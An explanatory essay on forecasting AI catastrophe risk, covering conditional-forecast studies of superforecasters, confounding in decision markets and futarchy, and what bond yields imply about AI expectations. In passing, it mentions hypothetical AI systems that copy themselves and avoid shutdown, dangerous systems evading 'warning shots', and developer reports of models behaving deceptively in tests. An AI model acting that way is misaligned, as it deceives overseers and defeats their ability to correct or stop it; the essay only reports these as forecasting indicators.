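With a sample this small, one person can change the ranking. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of essential services by 2030, but said that if it did, the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, although learning the outcome would move the forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average. Without it, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for all interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by more than a third. In the quick survey two months earlier, the same person's answers to the question scored 1.8%.

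Other people's answers were unstable too. For questions about 2030, the correlation between the quick scores and the slow ones was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue scored zero with everyone in the quick survey but came second among the 2030 questions in the slow one. Questions were kept partly because of their quick scores, so better ones may have been dropped. No difference between individual questions in the slow survey was statistically significant.

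The ninefold advantage also comes from comparing a shortlist with questions that nobody had chosen for this purpose. As a check, the researchers included two questions picked at random from those that did badly in the first round. These averaged 0.14%, about the same as the 0.12% for the ten popular questions, so at least part of the advantage came from selection rather than from the interviews. It is still easy to believe that the popular questions were uninformative, since few people would change their minds about extinction because an AI had made a film.

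Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the leading questions together: mass deaths, exclusion from services, power-seeking and pathogens. Their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. A set of questions can therefore matter far more than its individual scores suggest, though these forecasts came from an even smaller sample.

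### Could a near-term question settle the argument?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The eight superforecasters in the Conditional Trees study also took part, so the two projects are not independent. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for questions, usually about events before 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

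Neither group's forecast changed much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they hadn't changed their forecasts because of the arguments they had heard. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

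Learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. To see why the figure is so low, suppose two people consider whether testers will find dangerous abilities in an AI system by 2030.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find them | 60% | 40% | |
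| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 24% | 0.2% | 23.8 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 14% | 0.07% | 13.9 points |
| Current risk | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |

If we split the difference and give the discovery a 50% chance, the average future gap is 18.9 points, one point less than now. A discovery would actually widen the gap, because the concerned person would move further than the sceptic. If both people had given the discovery the same chance, the average gap would not shrink at all. Neither expects their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so in percentage points a question can bring them together only if they disagree about its answer. (The institute's own measure of disagreement is logarithmic, but it also averages the gap over the possible answers.)

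The two groups disagreed much more about later events. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. An answer in 2030 can hardly settle whether that will happen in 2045 or 2450. But both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

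The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would worry them, for example if METR, an organization that tests AI models, found a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If no such system appeared by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried. Both groups considered economic effects and most measures of AI progress weak evidence, though these get much more public attention.

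Better questions may exist. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that people often divide the same problem differently, so asking everyone the same questions can hide why they disagree. Someone who thinks everything depends on competent institutions may see two questions as nearly the same, while someone else sees them as separate. The post suggests that people forecast each other's questions. It also describes a small 2023 contest in which participants rated questions from a version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than questions written by people. AI models have improved a lot since then, so finding good questions may no longer take dozens of interviews.

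### Warning shots

In the Conditional Trees study, experts thought the risk of extinction would rise from their current estimate of 17% to about 32%, a factor of 1.9, if AI shut many people out of essential services. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study, read its diagram as showing that extinction was more than twice as likely with such a "warning shot" as without one. This surprised him because a warning shot would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but could also frighten governments and companies into acting. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at avoiding warning shots.

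The response to a warning shot would have to be very effective to outweigh the evidence that AI is hard to control. Suppose an expert gives a 25% chance that AI will be hard to control, and puts the risk of extinction at 50% in that case and 4% otherwise. The chance of a warning shot is 60% if AI is hard to control and 20% if it isn't. Seeing one would raise the chance that AI is hard to control from 25% to 50%, and the risk of extinction, before any response, to 27%. Without a warning shot, the risk would be about 11%. The response would have to cut the 27% risk by about 60% before a warning shot implied a lower risk than no warning shot.

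The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so readers shouldn't put much weight on any one number. They also suggested that this kind of event might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. Finally, they noted that the concerned group in the earlier project, which included many of the same people, had said that warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower the risk, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave.

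The third point is the most persuasive because the two questions have different criteria. The question about exclusion from services can resolve Yes even if AI does nothing against anyone's wishes. A government could trigger a Yes by deliberately using AI to keep more than 10% of its population off parts of the internet for three months, and it would have no reason to be alarmed by its own policy. The expert who proposed the question had also specified that the response would be inadequate, but the final criteria left this out. The question about a million deaths kept that condition, so a Yes there would mean that people had already done too little in response to the warning.

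### What has changed by late 2026

Most of these questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, and McCaslin and colleagues proposed surveying the forecasters again only once the questions begin to resolve in 2030. A proper test of whether the forecasters update as they said they would is therefore years away.

One of the study's questions is whether deep learning revenue will keep doubling. This now looks more likely because revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than superforecasters expected, though the pace would have to last until 2030. Another question is whether an AI system will behave deceptively. The answer counts as Yes if a leading developer publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems did so. Developers have published such reports about behaviour in tests, so the answer is probably already Yes on a literal reading. The expert behind the question, however, was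 thinking of a case in which a deployed system did something bad and an investigation then ruled out a mistake. Superforecasters had said that a Yes would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of the risk, but anyone who was picturing a real incident could reasonably ignore a laboratory test.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public, along with four of the indicators and a conditional pair for each. This makes it possible to compare users' forecasts conditional on each event with their forecasts after it happens, although many other things will also have changed by then. Between July 2023 and early 2024, before any of the four leading questions had reached its deadline, one superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether recent events or thinking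 through the scenarios had caused the changes.

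## Why a conditional price is not a causal effect

Suppose a government is considering a pause in training the largest AI models. In two conditional markets, traders bet on whether an AI catastrophe will happen within ten years, counting only catastrophes that leave enough people alive to settle the bets. They put the chance at 17.3% if there is a pause and 13.7% if there isn't. A minister who relied on these prices would reject the pause, even though every trader might believe that a pause halves the risk.

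For example, suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Traders can't tell which, but the government has some evidence they don't have, and is six times as likely to pause if AI is dangerous as if it is fairly safe.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is so | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 2% |
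| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 1% |

The overall chance of a pause is 35%, and the two prices are

With a pause: (0.5 × 0.6 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1%) / 0.35 = 17.3%

Without a pause: (0.5 × 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2%) / 0.65 = 13.7%

The pause looks harmful because governments mostly pause when AI is dangerous. The chance that AI is dangerous is 86% if there is a pause and 31% if there isn't. In the same way, people in hospital die at a higher rate than people at home, mainly because hospitals admit sick people.

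Statisticians write P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen, which can differ from the conditional probability P(Y|X). A government that paused whatever its evidence showed would face a risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. One that never paused would face 21%. The minister needs these two numbers, but conditional contracts don't reward traders for supplying them. A trader who sold the first contract at 10.5 cents because pauses are helpful would lose 6.8 cents on average whenever a pause happened.

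The danger of AI is a confounder in this example, something that affects both the condition and the outcome. A confounder can create a gap between two prices even if the policy does nothing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes hypothetical markets on a nuclear attack on the United States, conditional on whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush wins the next election. Of seven equally likely scenarios, Clinton wins in three and Bush in four, and there is an attack in one of Clinton's three and one of Bush's four. The prices are therefore 33% and 25%. But the attacks depend only on whether Kim Jong Un stays in power, so the true risk is two in seven, or 29%, whoever wins.

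The outcome can also cause the condition. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect, but that voters demand out of fear once emissions have risen. Emissions would then be more likely to rise in the cases with a treaty. Requiring the condition to come before the outcome, such as a pause next year and a catastrophe after that, removes this problem. Confounders remain, because a decision next year can still reveal something about the people who made it. In 2022 a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought most of that gap was probably causal, but some of it could have arisen because a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks too.

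If traders could also bet on the confounder, we could calculate the causal estimate from separate prices, as in the 10.5% calculation above. Anders_H thought this impractical. Every yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, so ten of them would require 2,048 conditional prices for a choice between two policies. People also disagree about what the confounders are. For AI, the main one may be how dangerous the technology is, and nobody knows how to settle a contract on that in time.

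### Decision markets and futarchy

Confusing the two probabilities does the most harm when people act on the prices. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, meant to guide a choice. Robin Hanson described the idea in 1999, and notes from Open Philanthropy (2014) contain two of his examples. An aid organization could open markets on how much each proposed project would reduce deaths in a region, then fund the one with the largest predicted reduction. Investors could bet on a company's share price conditional on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

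Futarchy would apply this to government. Voters and their representatives would choose what to aim for and how to measure it, and a policy would become law if traders expected the measure to be higher with the policy than without it. Dynomight's objection to this has five steps:

1. To choose well, a government needs to know what each option would cause.
2. A conditional contract pays out only if the government takes the option, so traders bid according to what they expect in those cases.
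3. Those cases may differ from the others in ways that the option doesn't cause.
4. The price can therefore differ from the effect, even if traders make no mistakes.
5. Putting the market in charge doesn't help, because a decision by the market is itself evidence of what other traders know.

Hanson accepts the first four, so the dispute is about the fifth. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem, and in 2017 Abram Demski made essentially the same point as Dynomight.

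Dynomight illustrates this with Scott Alexander's suggestion that markets could predict which banned commenters he would reinstate if he read their appeals. Suppose he reads an appeal only if the market closes above 25%. The price is 30%, and a sceptic thinks the true chance is 20%. If the sceptic is wrong, the price will probably stay above 25% and the bet will stand, but if the sceptic is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and the platform will cancel the bet before it can pay. Sceptics therefore have little reason to bet, and without them prices are too high.

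### The two-coin market

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, who also proposed the combined shares described earlier, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market on Manifold. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, reproduces the rules:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails.
- Traders learn which kind coin B is 24 hours before the close.
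- At the close, the coin with the higher price is flipped and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded.

Anyone choosing between the coins before the reveal should pick A. But traders quickly bid coin B up to 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

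The traders were bidding sensibly. Let p be the price of coin B, and let c be the chance of a refund if coin B turns out to be the tails coin. If it is the heads coin, a contract pays $1. If it is the tails coin, the buyer gets p back with probability c and otherwise gets nothing. The buyer breaks even when

p = 0.59 + 0.41 × c × p

which gives

p = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

The price is 59 cents if there is no chance of a refund, and $1 if a refund is certain, because buyers then can't lose. A price of 90 cents corresponds to an 84% chance of a refund, so traders presumably allowed for some risk that the market would not react to the reveal.

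A 4% chance of a refund would be enough to raise coin B's price above coin A's, but choosing B would then be a mistake of only one percentage point. The same formula gives the refund chance needed for a larger mistake.

| Chance that coin B is the heads coin | Refund chance at which B costs more than A | Cost of wrongly choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 4% | 1 point |
| 50% | 33% | 10 points |
| 40% | 56% | 20 points |
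| 20% | 83% | 40 points |

Large mistakes are possible, but only if traders are fairly sure that someone will discover the truth before the decision. They can't all rely on each other to do that, because if nobody investigates and everyone bids B up in the hope of a refund, coin B gets flipped and its buyers lose money on average.

The rule chose well despite the misleading price. After the reveal, it would flip B if B was the heads coin and A otherwise, giving an 83.6% chance of heads overall. The 90-cent price would mislead only someone who acted on it before the reveal. The newsletter article calls the experiment an edge case and compares it to gerrymandering, a real fault in elections that doesn't justify abolishing them.

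### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone later uses that information to decide. Another of his posts, *Decision Selection Bias*, shows how this could distort advice about a chief executive. In a simpler version, there are two equally likely cases, and the board knows which is true but traders don't.

| | Shares if the executive goes | Shares if the executive stays | Board's decision |
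|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $100 | $90 | Dismiss |
| Case 2 | $100 | $104 | Keep |
| Average | $100 | $97 | |

Given what traders know, dismissing the executive is better by $3. But the board keeps the executive only in case 2, so the conditional prices are $100 for dismissal and $104 for staying, and keeping the executive wrongly appears better.

Hanson proposes three ways to avoid this. Decision makers can announce a decision's timing just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about new information emerging in between. People with inside information can trade or publish what they know. In the pause example, if traders learned from officials' evidence that AI was dangerous, they would price catastrophe at 20% with a pause and 40% without one, and the prices would correctly favor a pause. If nobody knows when the decision will come, decision makers can split it into steps.

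The last remedy addresses a second game by Dynomight, in which the bias lasts until the market closes. Each day, a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn. On a 1, the market closes at once; on a 2, traders learn what coin B is; on any other number, nothing happens. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so c is 50% and coin B trades at about 74 cents. Half the time, the market closes at that price and the worse coin is flipped. Under the same rules, even a coin with a 45% chance of being the heads coin would trade at 62 cents, above coin A.

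Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. Before the reveal, flipping A is worth 60 cents and flipping B is worth 59. If the reveal is sure to come in time, waiting is worth 83.6 cents, so it would have the highest price, as it should.

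This works for coins, but Dynomight responds that futarchy clearly doesn't work in general, so anyone who claims it works should state exactly which assumptions prevent the bias. Markets may also create confounders. Suppose a market decides whether to set up an emergency fund for AI accidents. If traders think approval would mean other traders know of a coming accident, they will expect bad outcomes whenever the fund exists and may reject a useful fund. Hanson's reply would cover this case only if the price includes everything traders know by the time of the decision. Some of the bias would remain if people held back information until the last minute or never traded.

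Hanson also considers the problem rare. In *Decision Selection Bias* he varied how closely the values of the two options were related, and the resulting advice was right in most versions. But his model is simple, and AI policy may be close to its worst case. Governments are likely to restrict AI when they have reason to fear it, and those reasons may be secret. The experts' forecasts about warning shots have the same problem, because they mix what a disaster would reveal with what it would cause. Hanson's remedies are also hard to apply when a law takes months to negotiate, new evidence arrives every week, and officials generally aren't allowed to bet on their own decisions.

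### Letting chance decide

Medical trials deal with confounders by assigning a drug at random, so that sick people are no more likely to get it than healthy ones. Dynomight describes a way to randomize in decision markets without leaving every decision to chance. The government promises to roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the government does what it likes, including following the market if it chooses. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the government decides by coin toss.

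Traders then care only about the cases in which the coin decides, and the coin is equally likely to order a pause whether AI is dangerous or safe. Catastrophe should trade at 10.5% with a pause and 21% without one. A government that learned this and paused whenever the die allowed would face an overall risk of

0.95 × 10.5% + 0.05 × 15.75% = 10.8%

compared with 15.0% if it had carried on as before. The die is worth rolling here, provided a pause has no other costs and the government wouldn't have worked out the answer anyway.

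Adopting random policies could be expensive, so Hanson suggests that a futarchy instead reject at random perhaps 5% of the changes it was about to adopt, and never adopt one at random. A commenter asked whether the market would then have to be conditional on the random draw, and the pause example suggests that it would. If the "no pause" market includes every case without a pause, catastrophe trades there at 14.2%, still below the 17.3% with a pause. If it includes only cases in which the random draw blocked a pause, catastrophe trades at 34.6%. The government then wanted to pause in both sets of cases, so the comparison correctly shows that pausing halves the risk.

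Random decisions also solve a problem with forecasters' incentives. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the market on A is cancelled. If the expert also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for improving the forecast for A. With Hanson's market maker and a b of $100, the expert earns about $2.16 on average from that improvement and loses nothing by lying about B, because the market on B is cancelled.

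Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty every forecaster's single best policy if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. If one option had no chance, two forecasters who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule could make each of them strictly prefer their own honest forecast. If every option has some chance, the market can divide each payment by the chance of the option it concerns. For an option with a 2.5% chance, the payment is multiplied by 40 if that option is chosen. Forecasters then expect the same reward for accuracy on every option and gain nothing by influencing the choice.

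This protection can be expensive for the sponsor. With b set to $100, the sponsor's maximum loss rises from about $69 to about $2,770 for an option with a 2.5% chance of being drawn, and to about $69,300 for one with a 0.1% chance. Without larger payments, traders have little reason to tie up money in a bet that will probably end in a refund. The draw should follow soon after trading ends so that most people get their money back quickly.

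The decision maker must also keep the promise to follow the die. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer, and a government that has just seen evidence for a pause would be under far more pressure to ignore the die. Their proof also assumes that forecasters have no stake in the decision, but AI companies betting on AI regulation would have one.

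Some designs avoid random decisions by giving up the open market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker can pay a single expert so that it is in the expert's interest to recommend the right option, but this loses the benefit of pooling many people's knowledge. Another design has several forecasters report at the same time, without seeing each other's answers. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under certain conditions, each forecaster's uncertainty about the other reports can replace a random draw.

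### AI decisions that could use a lottery

Deciding at random is most practical when there are many similar choices, a wrong one does little harm and the results come quickly. None of these conditions holds for a pause, a treaty or the nationalization of an AI company, but all three could hold for an agency that audits AI products.

Suppose traders bet on whether an audit of each product would find a serious flaw. The agency could borrow a scheme that Dynomight designed for the banned commenters. It would audit every product priced above 25% and a random tenth of the rest, with bets on that tenth multiplied by ten. Traders would then expect the same profit from a correct forecast whether the price was above or below 25%, so sceptics would have a reason to bet. The agency would have to audit a few products that are probably fine.

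Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* announced a plan to use conditional markets to choose projects for MARS, a programme in which researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety. If the organizers picked projects using information that traders lacked, the prices would partly reflect that information. Funding one or two projects by lottery would reduce the problem. Dynomight has proposed a similar scheme for expensive scientific trials, in which funders would choose 5% of the proposals at random to settle the bets and use the prices to choose another 10%.

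Chance sometimes affects decisions that nobody would make at random. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied, since luck largely determines who wins a close vote. Markets on the effects of an AI bill could likewise let bets stand only if the bill passes or fails by a vote or two. Such bets would usually be called off, and a narrow result might have effects of its own. For example, a law that barely passed could be easier to repeal, so its estimated effect might not apply to a law with broad support.

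### Decision markets in use

Most working decision markets belong to cryptocurrency projects. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, by October 2026 they governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, which are organizations whose members manage shared money through software and tradable tokens. On MetaDAO, the best-known platform, people trade a project's token in two markets for each proposal, one whose trades stand if the proposal passes and one whose trades stand if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price in the first market is high enough compared with the second. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a 3% margin and notes that the method seems useful only for decisions large enough to affect the token's price.

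In October 2025, after about $878,800 of trading, a MetaDAO market rejected a plan to sell $6 million of tokens to two venture capital firms at a discount of roughly 30%, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. In March 2026, after three days of trading, another market passed a proposal that forced a project called Ranger Finance to give up its treasury, and $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pools. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026) recounts that some token holders had accused the project's team of misrepresenting the business before raising money. Supporters saw the outcome as proof of the method's value, while opponents thought the method had given uninformed traders too much power, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*.

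These cases show that organizations will obey a market even when the stakes are high, but they can't show whether the decisions were right, because nobody knows what the tokens would have been worth otherwise. MetaDAO's use of average prices also allows the bias Hanson warns about, since prices from before new information appears still count toward the average. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if an exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that the exchange joins, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. Its price can still be high enough to pass, because traders expect it to pass mainly if the exchange joins. The post notes that its calculation overstates the effect, since the campaign would sometimes pass without the exchange and traders would allow for that.

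Optimism, another cryptocurrency network, ran a trial with a comparison group. From March to June 2025, a play-money market and the network's grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of its OP tokens. Two projects were on both lists. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets deposited in each project on the network. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's.

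That success came mainly from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst. It forecast about $239 million of growth for the five winners, but the actual figure was around $31 million. Forecasters had no money at stake, and some may have inflated their estimates to win grants for projects they liked. The council objected in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that most of the gain reflected cryptocurrency prices, and that it had to choose without knowing how the projects planned to use their grants.

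The trial also shows why a good forecast of growth may be a poor guide to where a grant would help. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, so a project that would have grown anyway could rank above one that needed the money. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later compared projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the forecasts for fifth and sixth place were almost identical. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how fast they had been growing beforehand. With 22 very different projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. To choose grants by their effect, the organizers would have needed to also forecast each project's growth without a grant, and to award at least some of the money by lottery.

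## Reading beliefs about AI from stocks, bonds and other markets

Investors have far more money in government bonds and company shares than in contracts on AGI, and bond and share prices should also depend on what people expect from AI. But a single price depends on too many other things for economists to infer those expectations from it, so they look at how two prices move together or how one price moves when there is news.

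### The contract on Saddam Hussein

In January 2003, weapons inspectors in Iraq found empty chemical warheads. CNN/Money (2003) reported that a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by the end of March jumped from 30 to 44, while oil rose to its highest price since November 2000 and US shares fell. These movements are evidence of how traders expected a war to affect the price of oil, even though no exchange offered a contract on the oil price if there was a war.

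Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, compared such movements from September 2002 to February 2003. The contracts, from the Irish exchange Tradesports, paid $10 if Saddam had lost power by a given date. (Manski's example of how far a price can differ from the average belief used one of them.) Suppose traders put the chance of war at P, and expect oil to cost W with a war and N without one. The current price should then be roughly

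P × W + (1 − P) × N

If news changes only P, the oil price changes by (W − N) times the change in P. The effect of war is therefore the b that best fits

change in oil price = a + b × change in P + other influences

The study put b at about $10 a barrel. When the contract implied a 75% chance of war and oil cost $35, traders were in effect expecting $37.50 with a war and $27.50 without one. The same method applied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gave a 1.5% fall for each ten-point rise in the chance of war. Moving from no chance of war to certainty would therefore cost shareholders about 15%, or $1.1 trillion.

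These estimates assume that the contract measured the chance of war. Its price closely followed the odds that a Slate journalist, who didn't know the betting existed, published each weekday. The estimates also assume that nothing else that moves oil prices systematically coincided with news about the war. A political crisis in Venezuela threatened oil supplies in the same months, so Leigh and colleagues controlled for the yield on bonds from Venezuela's state oil company. They could not control for everything the news revealed. If investors were also learning how the Bush administration would handle later conflicts, part of the 15% reflects those conflicts. The estimates also assume that the effect is linear, because they compare contract prices of 0 and 100, while the main contract traded only between 37 and 80.

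Finally, both prices have to react at about the same time. The estimated effect of war on shares was only 3.5%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when measured from one-day price changes, but 18.5% when measured from 20-day changes. The contracts' prices were noisy and slow to react, which is unsurprising given that total trading in all three was about $163,000.

### Why AI might raise interest rates

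Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply a related idea to AI without needing a prediction market. Their evidence is the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save too. In both cases, borrowers must offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. In the simplest version,

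r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ combines impatience with the annual risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about five points.

Nobody has seen real rates near 31%, so investors clearly aren't sure of such a boom. But a modest chance of one would have a much smaller effect. A bond that pays $1 in T years is worth what people expect that dollar to be worth to them. If there is a probability p that it will be worth nothing, because everyone is dead or has everything they want, the bond's price falls by a fraction p. Its yield then rises by

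−ln(1 − p) / T

a year. A chance of p can't raise the yield by more than this, because a dollar can't be worth less than nothing.

| Chance of extinction or unlimited plenty before the bond matures | Rise in ten-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

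Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider either outcome likely within ten years, but investors could still put the chance at 5% or 10%. In their original January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

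### The evidence and the objections

The argument requires real rates to rise with expected growth, which earlier research had often failed to find. Chow and colleagues thought those studies had measured expected inflation badly, so they used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth a year over the next decade, ten-year real rates were about 0.6 points higher in the countries with inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. Estimates based on changes over time ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

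The link seems real, but growth explained only a small part of the variation in rates. The study also left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, while the AI scenario involves a change of 29 points. Chow and colleagues reply that a change that large should outweigh everything else that affects rates. This prediction of the theory may be right, but no data could have tested it.

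The evidence on how people would invest in their future if they expected extinction comes from individuals who expect shorter lives. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An AI disaster that wrecked the economy without killing everyone could have the opposite effect and push interest rates down, because people save more when they fear being poor. Leigh and colleagues estimated that war in Iraq would lower the ten-year US bond yield by two-thirds of a percentage point, nearly all of it in the real yield.

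Uncertainty about growth can also lower rates. With a standard assumption about how growth varies, the equation becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − variance/(2σ²)

If σ is 0.5, raising expected growth from 1% to 2% adds two percentage points to the real interest rate. If growth also becomes uncertain, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the uncertainty cancels that increase.

Other objections concern how growth affects the value of a dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the goods people already buy would make an extra dollar less valuable, but if AI invents a treatment for ageing, people may want to save every dollar they can for it. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They accept another for people who care only about being richer than their neighbours, since a boom that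 makes everyone richer wouldn't change how much they want to save. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

People might also save more to own a share of the economy before AI takes over most work. Maresca (2025) modelled this competition for wealth in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* and still found that interest rates could rise well before AI transformed the economy.

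### Where real yields stand

Real yields have risen since the first version of the argument. The ten-year US real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In July the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.438%, the highest yield at such an auction since 2008 (Eastmoney, *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高*, 2026). The yield climbed from 2.63% to 2.92% over ten days in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

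The yield on ordinary ten-year bonds rose by 0.90 points over the past year. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) attributes all of that rise to the real yield, not to inflation. In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) had found that most of the increase since February came from the real yield.

Chow and colleagues would expect real yields to rise if investors were taking transformative AI more seriously. By the formula above, a 12% chance of extinction or unlimited plenty within ten years would account for the whole 1.3-point rise since 2022, if nothing else had changed. But government borrowing, central bank policy and investment also affect real yields. Companies that borrow to build data centers push rates up even if AI turns out to be only moderately useful. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest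 rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The increase since then could reflect those expectations, but we can't separate them from the other causes using the yield alone.

### Bond yields around model releases

One way to isolate AI's effect on yields is to look at them only when there is AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

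Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release and lasted for about six weeks after it. It may have started early because outsiders often see a model before its release. The testing organization METR, for instance, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

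To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. With 15 trading days counted on each side of a release, and after correcting for the many bonds tested, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With 30 days on each side, it would occur about 13% of the time, which is not statistically significant. In a second test, which allows one company's release to affect the timing of another's, these probabilities were 8% and 15%.

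The dates are so close together that the longer windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800, so an average day falls in more than two windows. Other major events also fall within the windows. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out. Dropping any single date changed the results little, but dropping certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant.

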